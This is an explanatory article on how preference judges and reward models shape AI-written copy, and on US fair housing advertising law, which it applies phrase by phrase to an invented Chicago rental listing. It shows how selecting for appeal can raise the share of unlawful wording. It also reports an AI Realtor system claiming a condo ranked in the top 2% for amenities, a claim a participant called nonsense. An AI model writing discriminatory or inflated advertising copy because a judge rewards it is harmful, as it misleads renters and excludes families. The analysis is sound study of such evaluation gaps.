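# Preference judges and advertising law: when highly rated AI copy is unlawful

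## What a preference judge is and how it shapes a model's writing

A preference judge is a person or a model that picks the better of two texts, or scores a single text, by general standards of quality. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI writing tools, use these judges to train a model to write better and to test whether the training worked. They need judges because much of what people ask a model to write has no correct answer that a program could check, as it could check a sum. For example, a program can't check whether an advertisement will persuade anyone to call the business.

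But an advertiser has to satisfy the law as well as the reader, and US law regulates even the wording of housing advertisements. Here are two invented descriptions of the same two-bedroom rental flat in Chicago.

> **Listing A.** Two-bedroom apartment, second floor of a brick three-flat. Renovated kitchen, hardwood floors, washer and dryer in the unit, one parking space. Heat included. $2,100 a month, available May 1. Call to arrange a viewing.

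> **Listing B.** Morning light pours into this beautifully renovated two-bedroom, perfect for a young couple. Cook in a sparkling new kitchen, then unwind in a quiet adult building in a safe neighborhood, steps from St. Odile's Church. Hardwood floors, in-unit laundry, parking and heat included. $2,100 a month, available May 1. No vouchers. Come and see it before it's gone!

(Vouchers are government subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent.) The rent, date and amenities match. A general judge may well prefer B, which addresses the reader and describes life in the flat. Parts of B may also be unlawful, and most of the doubtful phrases help make it inviting.

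### From comparisons to a score

Preference data begin with people comparing pairs of texts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of such comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The researchers took requests that real users had typed into chatbots, had two models answer each one, and showed both answers to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator chose a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded their average to a whole number, but discarded the pair if even those three were too far apart. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the collection holds 40,476 comparisons.

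Suppose four annotators compare listing A with listing B, using positive scores to favor B, and give 2, 2, 1 and −1. The −1 is dropped as an outlier, the other three average 1.67, and the final score is recorded as 2, meaning B is better. If the fourth annotator marked B down because "quiet adult building" sounded like a legal problem, the final score doesn't reflect that objection.

The guidelines give annotators little reason to raise such an objection. Annotators rate correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, simplicity of language, length, and overall helpfulness, and are told to base their preference mainly on helpfulness. The law comes up mostly as a reason to skip a task. Annotators flag requests for legal, medical, financial or insurance advice, and requests for unsafe content, which includes illegal activities and stereotyping. A request for a rental listing is not a request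 for advice and looks harmless, so it would probably stay in, and no rating would then cover whether a landlord may publish the result. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions more generally that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

People cannot read every draft that a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model that gives any text a numerical score. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one text to the other. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the scores of the two listings:

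P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(A)))

With s(A) = 1.0 and s(B) = 2.2, the difference is 1.2 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77.

To fit the scores, developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a finished text into a single number. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text the annotators chose. In the example, the loss is about 0.26 if they chose B and about 1.46 if they chose A. The procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen texts and lowers the scores of rejected ones. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes tend to make the model memorize the training pairs.

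The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and no point on the scale marks a text as fit to publish. The loss also depends only on which text won, so if warm descriptions of the ideal tenant keep winning, the reward model can learn to score them highly whatever the annotators' reasons were.

### How the score changes what a model writes

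In preference training, the model writes a text in response to a request, and the reward model scores it. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the writing model's weights so that texts that scored better than expected become more probable and texts that scored worse become less probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the model's writing shifts toward whatever scores well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the model drifts from a frozen copy of its earlier version, which keeps it from abandoning ordinary language as its scores rise. The penalty depends on how far the model has drifted, not on whether its writing is lawful.

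The effect can be large. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model built from their English-language comparisons. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, and its score on the creative tasks in another test, WildBench, rose from 55.5 to 65.0. Both tests also use language models as judges, so one preference judge shaped the writing and another graded it. The gains are good evidence that the model learned to produce text that judges prefer, but much weaker evidence about any quality that neither judge was assessing.

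Best-of-n selection uses the same score without any training. The model writes n drafts of the same text, the reward model scores each, and the program keeps the highest. If four drafts of the Chicago listing score 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 and 0.4, the landlord gets the third. According to Lambert, the premium tiers of chatbots often use related techniques, with extra computation for a single answer. The program cannot reject all four drafts, even if every one contains the same unlawful phrase, and it discards a plain, lawful draft that comes second.

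Developers can also combine the two approaches. In rejection sampling, they generate perhaps 10 to 30 drafts for each request, keep the best by score, and train the model further on those. A phrase that helps a draft win then becomes part of the model's training data.

### Language models in place of human raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so since 2023 developers have increasingly handed the work to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to compare texts or check a text against stated criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) supplied much of the justification. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters about as often as they agreed with each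 other: 85% versus 81% of the time excluding ties, and 66% versus 63% including them.

That result supports using a capable model in place of people to predict which answer they will choose. It gives no reason to think that the model will notice something the people were never asked about.

The instructions that Zheng and colleagues wrote have become a standard example and still appear in the November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook. The model is to act as an impartial judge and pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It should consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It should explain its reasoning, disregard the order, length and source of the answers, and then declare a winner or a tie. In a companion version, the judge scores a single text from 1 to 10.

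Legality is not one of the six criteria. Listing B does at least as well as listing A on most of them, and clearly better on creativity. Accuracy hardly separates the two, since a judge given only the text cannot inspect the flat. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a judge might still raise a legal problem, but the prompt does not include an instruction to do so. Zheng and colleagues say that their study "largely neglects safety", and they expected that others could cover such matters by changing the prompt.

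*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces Arena-Hard's instructions for its judge. The judge first writes its own answer, then assesses whether each assistant's answer correctly responds to the request, how creative it is, and what important information it leaves out. A judge following these steps might well write a listing much like B and compare the assistants' answers with it.

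LLM judges are now used in training too. They can label the pairs that go into a reward model or score drafts directly during training. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while data from models are consistent but more biased. That consistency is a drawback when the error is a legal omission, because an LLM judge with a gap in its instructions may repeat the omission across the whole dataset, whereas one careless annotator spoils only a few comparisons.

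### Rubrics and two kinds of error

The obvious remedy is to give the judge a rubric, a set of written criteria that it must apply. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, treat a judge's verdict as depending on the text, the context (which includes the rubric), and whether the judge sees one text or two. The same text can properly receive different verdicts under different rubrics. They also list limited adaptation to field-specific criteria among the main weaknesses of existing LLM judges.

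According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a good rubric covers several dimensions of quality, including factual accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and gives more weight to the important ones. Each item should also make sense on its own, so that a judge can apply it without specialist knowledge. By that standard, "does not say what kind of family the flat would suit" is a better item than "complies with housing law", though someone who knows the law has to write it.

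Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, divide rubric items into hard rules, which a text must satisfy to be acceptable, and principles, which it can satisfy to a degree. A text earns one point or none for each hard rule, and less than one point for all the principles together. A text that meets one more hard rule therefore always ranks higher, however vivid the other text's language. A legal requirement fits naturally among the hard rules, but a model writes the rubric from the user's request and may leave it out. If a landlord asks for an appealing listing of under 100 words that states the rent, the rubric will probably cover length, rent and appeal, and B will do very well. The rubric will include housing law only if the model infers that a competent reader would expect it.

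Their experiments also give a reason to be careful about how such a model learns to write rubrics. When they trained it further by rewarding rubrics that led the judge to the answer people preferred, the judge predicted preferences more accurately, but the rubrics became less similar to those experts had written for the same tasks.

A judge with a legal criterion can still pass an unlawful text (a missed violation) or flag a lawful one (a false alarm). The counts below come from an invented example in which the judge checks 100 listings, 20 of them unlawful.

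| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful listing | 12 | 8 (missed violations) | 20 |
| Lawful listing | 6 (false alarms) | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

This check gives the right answer on 86 of 100 listings, but it misses 8 of the 20 unlawful ones (40%) and flags 6 of the 80 lawful ones. A check that passed everything would be right on 80 listings and miss all 20 violations. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most texts are lawful, and the two error rates need to be reported separately. Making the check stricter will usually catch more violations but also flag more lawful listings. These false alarms matter because they can lead to lawful, useful details being removed from advertisements.

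### Whether readers like it, whether it is true, whether it is lawful

A single score for which text is "better" tends to merge three questions: whether readers like the text, whether it is true, and whether the advertiser may lawfully publish it. Pairwise comparisons mainly measure the first. Answering the second requires evidence about the flat, and answering the third requires a rule and a judgment about how that rule applies to the words.

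The answers can differ for the same sentence. Every checkable statement in listing B might be accurate: the church could stand at the end of the block, all the current tenants could be adults, and the landlord could really intend to refuse vouchers. A fact-checker would then pass the listing, but the legal question would remain unresolved. Listing A could contain an exaggerated claim about the parking but nothing about who should live there.

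*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a chapter on persuasive writing that presents AI Realtor, a system that writes descriptions of Chicago homes for sale from their recorded attributes. The system shows how research has so far dealt with persuasiveness, accuracy and legal compliance. Human readers rated its descriptions as more persuasive than those of professional agents, and a separate check found their accuracy comparable or better. The chapter leaves legal compliance to future work, calling compliance filters for regulated fields such as housing and finance "a crucial next step".

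## What makes a housing advertisement unlawful in the United States

Section 804(c) of the Fair Housing Act of 1968 concerns words, while most of the Act concerns conduct, such as refusing to rent to someone or lying about whether a flat is still available. A landlord can violate this section with a listing alone, without turning anyone away. It is codified at 42 U.S.C. 3604(c), under *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*.

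### What section 804(c) covers

The provision applies to anyone who makes, prints or publishes a notice, statement or advertisement "with respect to the sale or rental of a dwelling", or who causes someone else to do so. It can cover a landlord who writes a listing, an agent who posts it and a newspaper that runs it. Publishing does not depend on how the text was written, so a landlord who posts a model's draft has published it just as if he had typed it himself. Whether the website or the maker of the writing tool is also liable is a separate and harder question.

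"Statement" covers much more than advertisements. *Discriminatory advertisements, statements and notices*, a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal agency that enforces the Act, applies to oral and written statements, including application forms, by people engaged in selling or renting. Another paragraph, in the Code's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act*, adds photographs, illustrations and symbols that convey that a home is or isn't available to a particular group.

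The text must also indicate a "preference, limitation, or discrimination". "No children" is a limitation. Friendly copy can meet this requirement by indicating a preference. "Ideal for a single professional" excludes nobody, but it shows which tenants the landlord would like, and the Act forbids "any preference". An advertisement that indicates only an intention to discriminate later also meets the requirement.

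Finally, the preference must concern one of seven protected classes, the characteristics on which the Act forbids discrimination. The 1968 text listed race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, then disability (the Act's word is "handicap") and familial status in 1988. Familial status roughly means having children, and HUD (2024), in guidance on digital advertising, described it as also covering pregnancy and people seeking legal custody of a child under eighteen. Age, marital status, occupation and income are not on the list, so a federal complaint about the words "young couple" has to argue that they imply a preference for people without children, not for young people.

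### The ordinary reader test

Courts decide whether a housing advertisement indicates a preference by how an ordinary reader would naturally understand its words. This test goes back to *United States v. Hunter*, a case against the publisher of The Courier, a Maryland newspaper that ran an advertisement for an apartment in a "private white home". The U.S. District Court, D. Maryland, noted in 1971 that the government had never before sued a newspaper publisher under the Act. On appeal in 1972, the Fourth Circuit found that an ordinary reader would see a racial preference in the choice of tenants. According to Casemine's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Civil Rights Act's §3604(c) Applicability to Newspaper Housing Advertisements*, the publisher had argued that the provision did not apply to newspapers and that, if it did, it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The court rejected both arguments.

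*Hunter* was an easy case because the advertisement used the words "white home." *Ragin v. New York Times* (Second Circuit, 1991) was harder because the complaint was about pictures. The plaintiffs alleged that the paper's housing advertisements had for years shown almost only white models. The court applied the same test, imagining a reader who is neither unusually suspicious nor unusually insensitive, and let the suit proceed.

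Rosman (1993), in *Ambiguity and the First Amendment*, objected that nobody had explained how a court finds out what the ordinary reader perceives, or how the judges in *Hunter* had done so. He also pointed out that in the *New York Times* litigation, the Second Circuit's opinion suggested that the relevant person was an ordinary reader of a particular race, while the trial judge had in mind simply an ordinary reader. The difference matters for mild wording such as "perfect for a young couple," which a mother of two may take as a hint not to call even though a childless reader might overlook it.

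The test still stands, although Rosman's objection has merit. In its 2024 guidance, HUD stated that an advertisement violates section 804(c) if it indicates discrimination to an ordinary reader, whether or not the advertiser intended to discriminate. HUD cited decisions from the Second, Fourth and Seventh Circuits, the latest from 2015. The Seventh Circuit covers Illinois, so its decision, *White v. HUD* (2007), governs the Chicago listings.

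A landlord who meant "adult building" as a compliment to his tenants therefore cannot use his good intentions as a defense. Similarly, a neutral listing does not usually violate section 804(c) just because its author privately hoped for childless tenants, although turning away a family that answers it may violate other parts of the Act.

The test is what a reader understands from the advertisement, so she may prefer a listing and still understand from it that the landlord would rather not have children in the apartment.

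### Exemptions that stop short of advertising

The Fair Housing Act's advertising rule applies even to small landlords who are exempt from much of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Effective dates of certain prohibitions* exempts two groups: owners who rent out rooms or units in a building for no more than four families and live in one of the units themselves, and, under several conditions, private owners of up to three single-family houses. But the exemption begins "Nothing in section 3604 of this title (other than subsection (c))", and subsection (c) is the advertising rule.

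Listing A describes the building as a brick three-flat. If the owner lives on the first floor, federal fair housing law may allow her to refuse to rent the second floor to a family with children, but it prohibits her from advertising that she will. (A separate 1866 statute forbids racial discrimination in buildings of any size.) The advertising ban keeps openly discriminatory notices from discouraging many more people than one landlord could refuse, though it also means a family may learn of the refusal only after a wasted visit. The owner of a single-family house is exempt only if she rents without a broker and without publishing a notice that violates section 804(c), so one unlawful phrase in her advertisement can make the refusal itself subject to the Act.

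Housing for older persons is different because its exemption extends to advertising. The Act's rules on familial status do not apply to housing occupied only by people aged 62 or over. They also do not apply to a community for people aged 55 and over if at least 80% of its occupied units have a resident of that age and it publishes and follows a policy of operating as housing for that age group. Such a community may advertise that it is for people aged 55 and over, but it may not advertise for Christians or white tenants, because the exemption covers only familial status.

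The text of a listing can't prove that a building qualifies as housing for older people, so HUD treated the person who places an advertisement differently from the person who prints it. Achtenberg (1995), in *Guidance Regarding Advertisements Under §804(c) of the Fair Housing Act*, told HUD's staff that a newspaper may rely on an owner's assurance that a building qualifies, while the owner remains responsible if the assurance is false. She gave similar advice about "female roommate wanted". The phrase is acceptable where people share living space, and a newspaper may take the advertiser's word that they do, but a landlord who uses it for a self-contained flat can be liable.

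### Listing B, phrase by phrase

Achtenberg was then HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, and her memorandum is still the most useful official guide to individual phrases. She wrote it because people outside HUD had been reading the department's advertising guidelines so broadly that they saw violations in harmless words. Much of it lists phrases that HUD would not pursue, such as "master bedroom", "rare find", "desirable neighborhood", "great view", "walk-in closets", "family room" and "quiet streets". The prohibited examples are fewer and blunter, such as "white family home", "no Irish", "no Jews" and "no wheelchairs". The principle behind both lists is that an advertiser may describe the property, its services and its surroundings, but may not refer to a protected class when describing who should live there.

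The memorandum is still official HUD guidance, at least formally. HUD has withdrawn 21 fair housing documents in two rounds since September 2025, one of them only in part, and the memorandum is on neither list. But it is guidance to staff and does not bind courts. The guidelines it interprets, part 109 of HUD's regulations, were removed from the Code of Federal Regulations on May 1, 1996. *Fair Housing Logo Use, Poster & Advertising Rules* reprints them anyway, with an editor's note that they apparently still represent HUD's position except where Achtenberg's memorandum replaced them. The real estate trade also still uses the memorandum. Oregon Realtors' *Permissible Advertisements Under the Fair Housing Act* (2024) presented it to members as the guide to permissible wording.

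The classification below applies the statute, the ordinary reader test and the memorandum to listing B.

| Phrase | Federal position | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect for a young couple" | Clearly unlawful | States a preference for couples |
| "adult building" | Unlawful here | Lawful only in qualifying housing for older persons |
| "quiet" | Lawful | Describes the place |
| "safe neighborhood" | Disputed, probably lawful | Whether a reader takes it as a comment on who lives there |
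| "steps from St. Odile's Church" | Disputed, probably lawful | Landmark or religious signal |
| "No vouchers" | Not a federal protected class | State and city law; unlawful in Chicago |
| Light, kitchen, floors, laundry, parking, heat, rent, date | Lawful | Only whether they are true |
| "before it's gone" | Lawful | Only whether it misleads |

The first phrase is the least doubtful. Achtenberg wrote that advertisements may not "state a preference for adults, couples or singles", and "perfect for" states a preference in ordinary English. A landlord who meant only to convey the size of the flat could have used a description the memorandum lists as acceptable, such as "two bedroom" or "cozy".

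"Adult building" would be lawful in a genuine community for people over 55, but this landlord undermined that defense by advertising to a young couple. The fact that all the current tenants are adults does not help him. HUD's old part 109 listed "adult building", alongside "Jewish home", as wording that conveys a discriminatory preference, and an ordinary reader with a toddler would probably draw the same conclusion today. "Quiet" is innocent by itself, but next to "adult" it makes matters slightly worse because it suggests a reason for keeping children out.

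The church is a harder case. Achtenberg allowed "apartment complex with chapel" and "kosher meals available" because describing a facility does not state a preference for the people likely to use it. A church down the street seems weaker evidence of preference than a chapel on the premises. But part 109 had treated references to a synagogue, congregation or parish as possible indications of a religious preference, and the memorandum does not address nearby places of worship. Under the memorandum, a religious name or symbol standing alone, such as "Roselawn Catholic Home" or a cross, may indicate a preference, but a disclaimer of discrimination cures the problem. If the landlord mentioned the church along with the bus stop and the supermarket, most readers would take it as a direction. The church is more noticeable as the only landmark in the listing, but mentioning it is probably still lawful.

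The memorandum also limited which phrases HUD's trained staff could judge on their own. They could process a complaint at once if the guidelines, the memorandum or a court decision clearly covered the wording. They needed approval from headquarters if a phrase had to be interpreted in context or if none of those sources dealt with it explicitly. Under that procedure, staff could have processed a complaint about "perfect for a young couple" at once but would have needed approval for one about St. Odile's.

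### Vouchers, and why the address matters

Whether a housing advertisement can lawfully say "no vouchers" depends on where the property is. Federal law does not list source of income as a protected class, so a landlord in a state and city with no rule against the phrase can usually print it without violating section 804(c).

A landlord in Chicago can't advertise that he refuses housing vouchers. Illinois added source of income to the real estate provisions of its Human Rights Act effective January 1, 2023, and the state's Department of Human Rights treats vouchers as a source of income. The act applies to advertisements as well as to refusals. Chicago's own ordinance had protected source of income long before that. The state act also protects marital status and people aged 40 and over, so "couple" and "young" raise questions under state law that they don't raise under federal law.

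New York City's law added age, citizenship status, sexual orientation, lawful occupation, partnership status and lawful source of income, including federal Section 8 vouchers, according to the Habitat Group's *Make Sure Your Advertising Complies with Fair Housing Laws* (2013). A checker that checks only for the seven federal classes would pass "No vouchers" in Chicago or New York. One that applied Chicago's rule everywhere would wrongly flag the phrase in places where it is lawful.

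Even where no local rule exists, refusing vouchers can raise a federal question of disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected class without sufficient justification. Suppose that 20% of Black renters and 5% of white renters looking for a flat at this price rely on vouchers (the figures are invented). Under the three-step framework in HUD's 2024 guidance, the plaintiff would first have to prove that refusing vouchers had a discriminatory effect. The landlord would then have to prove that the policy was necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, perhaps avoiding the program's paperwork. If the landlord succeeded, the plaintiff could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. These questions concern the policy and its effects in a particular market, so no one could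 decide them from the listing alone.

### What HUD withdrew

The wording of section 804(c) has not changed since 1988. HUD's account of what the Act requires has changed several times since 2024.

The April 2024 guidance dealt mainly with how digital platforms choose who sees an advertisement. HUD warned that a system may learn that women click on some advertisements more than men do, and then show them only to women, without the advertiser requesting this or knowing about it. It also warned about showing different groups different versions of an advertisement because testing or machine learning predicts that each version will do better with its audience. One example was a mortgage advertisement that shows men the available interest rates and women the line "getting a mortgage is easy!" Neither version states a preference about anyone, but HUD objected that women would get less information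 because of their sex. A judge that scores one text at a time cannot detect this difference.

HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), published on April 6, announced that the department had withdrawn this guidance and seven other documents, effective September 17, 2025. The National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2025) had told the trade about the internal memoranda in October, but anyone relying on the official register would have treated the guidance as current all winter.

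HUD gave general reasons and did not dispute the 2024 document point by point. It now keeps guidance only if a statute requires it or if the guidance is necessary, is consistent with the law and reduces compliance burdens. In HUD's view, some earlier guidance had gone beyond the statute and purported to bind the public without the procedure required for a regulation. Under the same notice, HUD will still enforce the text of the Act, and private parties keep their right to sue.

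*Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025) listed a second batch of thirteen items that no longer expressed the official position of HUD's general counsel. According to *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026), HUD published the list only on July 17, 2026, some ten months after it took effect. The list includes a November 2024 document on source-of-income restrictions and a 2021 memorandum applying *Bostock v. Clayton County* to housing. In *Bostock*, an employment case, the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. HUD's 2024 guidance accordingly read "sex" in the Fair Housing Act to include sexual orientation and gender identity. The statute's wording has not changed, and a court could still read it that way, but this is no longer HUD's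 official reading. The law is clearer in Illinois, where the state act explicitly protects sexual orientation.

### The dispute over "safe neighborhood"

The remaining doubtful phrase in listing B may count as steering, which means directing people toward or away from homes or areas because of a protected class. For some years real estate companies had treated talk of crime and schools as likely steering. Realtor.com removed crime data from its site in 2021, and Redfin and Trulia took similar positions. The Realtors' association published articles advising agents to send clients' questions about schools to the school district.

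Craig Trainor, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, rejected that caution in an April 24, 2026 "Dear Colleague" letter, *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality* (Trainor, 2026). He wrote that agents may share crime and school data "in an equal and consistent manner" and may truthfully answer nonracial questions about crime and schools. He also wrote that state and local agencies in HUD's enforcement program should not find discrimination because agents do this, and that private groups should not spend HUD grants on complaints about it.

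Trainor's main argument is that steering requires intent. The regulations forbid discouraging a buyer or assigning her to an area "because of" race, and he reads those words as referring to the agent's reasons. He relies on a 1990 opinion in which the Seventh Circuit said that a broker who steers every customer to the same neighborhood, regardless of race, is not guilty of racial steering. On this view, an agent who recommends low-crime areas to all clients is treating them equally. He adds that a general ban on discussing crime or schools would raise serious First Amendment problems.

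The argument is strong for an agent's conversations with clients, where steering is wrong because it treats people unequally, but it is weaker for a published listing. Trainor notes that steering claims can also arise under section 804(c). In that section, however, "based on" describes the preference that the text indicates, and several appeals courts have held that a violation does not require intent on the advertiser's part. Trainor's letter does not overrule those decisions. "Safe neighborhood" is also an unsupported opinion rather than data, and some readers may take it as a remark about the residents' race.

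Still, the phrase most likely passes the ordinary reader test. Achtenberg accepted "desirable neighborhood", which is just as vague, and most people want safety and would take the word at face value. The phrase would be easier to defend if the landlord cited the same police statistics in every listing, and harder if he called only his mostly white areas safe. A reviewer could detect that selective use only by comparing his listings.

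The National Association of Realtors (NAR), which the letter criticizes by name, accepted the letter's conclusion with a reservation. In *FAQs on steering crime and schools*, NAR agrees that buyers should have access to accurate and complete data, but reminds agents that directing clients by protected characteristic is still illegal. In *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, the law firm Cooley advised real estate professionals to check state obligations separately, because states may keep disparate impact standards or impose further duties on them.

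### HUD's proposal on disparate impact

On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the issue to the courts. It issued the first in 2013, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Act allows disparate impact claims. HUD rewrote the regulation in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 approach in 2023.

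The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. On August 10, HUD (2026) issued a supplement that would remove similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal housing money, and Williams (2026) gave October 9 as the last day for comments. HUD had published no final rule by early December, so the 2023 regulation remained in force. Its staff had already stopped using it, however. According to NAR's October 2025 summary, a memorandum of September 16, 2025 told them not to rely on disparate impact and to give priority to strong evidence of intentional discrimination against genuine buyers and renters. (The federal rules on credit discrimination have moved in the same direction.)

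HUD defends the deletion on two grounds. First, it follows an April 2025 executive order in arguing that disparate impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, even if everyone had an equal chance. Building on this argument, HUD's August supplement raised a constitutional concern that the rules for funding recipients may lead an organization that fears liability for unequal results to start balancing results by race, which is itself discrimination. Second, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so HUD believes its regulation adds little.

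Opponents reply that the practical loss would be considerable. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concedes that protection under the Act would survive the deletion, but expects claims to become more complex and harder to enforce. Blackwell and Kelkar (2026), in *NLIHC Submits Comments Opposing HUD's Proposed Disparate Impact Rule*, report that the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, opposed the proposal as an attempt to eliminate a civil rights tool. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog for regulated companies, expects a narrower effect. It says businesses would arguably lose a uniform federal framework, but federal courts could still hear claims under *Inclusive Communities*, and state laws that authorize such claims would be unaffected.

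The proposal matters less for the wording of advertisements than the debate about it might suggest. "Perfect for a young couple" violates section 804(c) because it indicates a preference against families with children, and no one has to show how many families it kept away. The proposal matters more for neutral policies, such as refusing vouchers, and for systems that decide who sees an advertisement.

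### Who still enforces the rule

A change in HUD's priorities matters sooner than a change in its legal theories, because fewer people may act on a violation. In its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of the private groups that handle most complaints, accuses the administration of attacking the infrastructure that makes the Act effective. The report counts 20,805 complaints that these groups and the Justice Department processed in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance attributes the fall partly to funding cuts that forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services, and it denies that discrimination declined. The figures can't show whether it did, because they cover every kind of housing complaint, not only advertising, and leave out HUD's own cases, which HUD refused to share for the first time.

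States have moved in the opposite direction from HUD. NFHA (2026) reported on September 17, 2026 that fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable, and saying they would keep enforcing them. In October 2025, NAR expected HUD's new positions to have little effect on state and local enforcement or on private suits because of *Loper Bright*, the decision HUD now cites for deleting its rule. Under that decision, courts would owe no more deference to HUD's withdrawal of its guidance than to the guidance itself.

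According to HUD's April 2026 notice, a person harmed by a discriminatory practice has two years to sue. A landlord who publishes listing B in December 2026 could therefore be sued in federal court over the phrase "adult building" until late 2028. The judge will interpret the statute independently, whatever HUD's guidance is by then.

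## How training for appeal can favor unlawful or misleading copy

A preference judge that takes no account of the law can still make unlawful advertisements more common when the words that break the law also make the text more appealing. Rewarding that appeal also rewards the unlawful wording.

### What selection does to the share of unlawful drafts

Suppose a model writes drafts of the Chicago listing, and 10% of them contain a forbidden phrase such as "perfect for a young couple". A program then uses best-of-n selection, keeping whichever draft scores highest. If the phrase doesn't affect the score, an unlawful draft is as likely to win as a lawful one, so about 10% of the winners will be unlawful whether the program chooses from two drafts or two hundred.

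Now suppose that the phrase adds one standard deviation to the score, which is roughly the typical difference between a draft and the average, and that the scores of both kinds of draft follow a normal curve with the same spread. An unlawful draft now scores higher than a lawful one 76% of the time. A batch of eight contains at least one unlawful draft 57% of the time. The model still writes the phrase in one draft out of ten, but the program picks an unlawful draft for 27% of the landlord's listings.

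The 27% comes from the following formula, where n is the number of drafts, p is the share containing the phrase, d is the boost in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve:

P(winner is unlawful) = n · p · ∫ φ(x − d) · [(1 − p) · Φ(x) + p · Φ(x − d)]^(n − 1) dx

The term φ(x − d) gives the likelihood that an unlawful draft scores x, and the bracket gives the chance that any other draft scores lower. When d is 0, the formula gives p, so selection leaves the unlawful share unchanged. With p = 0.1 and d = 1, it gives 15% for two drafts, 20% for four, 27% for eight and 34% for sixteen, so the most appealing draft is more likely to be unlawful when it is chosen from a larger set.

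These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the phrase raised a draft's score by half a standard deviation, it would appear in 18% of ads selected from eight drafts. If the judge instead lowered the score by a full standard deviation, the share would fall to 2%, which is why including legality in the score is attractive. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent. If the landlord's request mentions a young couple, all eight drafts may contain the phrase, and selection then makes no difference.

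Still, phrases that name an ideal tenant could plausibly raise a listing's ratings. They turn a list of rooms into a scene with people in it, and general judges reward vivid writing. A mother of two might dislike "perfect for a young couple", but an annotator grading the text is not looking for a flat and is not harmed by the phrase.

Training can compound the effect when it uses the winning drafts as examples, as rejection sampling does. If the model learned to use the phrase exactly as often as the winners do, 27% of its next drafts would contain it, and a second round of best-of-8 selection would put it in more than half of the winners. Real training doesn't match its examples this exactly, but it also makes the phrase more common.

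### Copy that buyers prefer

In *AI Realtor* (2025, revised May 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues describe in detail how a system can write property copy that buyers like. They collected more than 50,000 Zillow listings from the 30 most populous US cities and built a three-module system around OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The grounding module predicts which selling points a home can credibly claim. A high floor and southern exposure, for instance, might support "bright room". The researchers used language models to extract selling points from descriptions by human agents, then trained a small neural network to predict them from each home's recorded attributes. The network was right 69% of the time on listings it had not seen, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. To exclude poor writing, the researchers trained it only on listings with many likes per view. Appeal therefore influenced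 the system before any buyer had compared two descriptions, although people presumably like a listing for the house as well as the prose.

The personalization module adapts the copy to one buyer, who rates the importance of features from 1 to 5. The program raises a feature's score by 0.01 for each rating point above 2, so a rating of 5 adds only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt probably affects the copy more than this adjustment does, because it includes the buyer's preferences and an instruction to emphasize whatever matches them.

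The marketing module compares a home with similar and nearby listings and picks out features on which the home ranks in the top 30%. It wrote lines such as "a rarity in similarly priced listings", which one participant specifically praised. It also claimed that a condo was in the top 2% for amenities, which another participant called nonsense.

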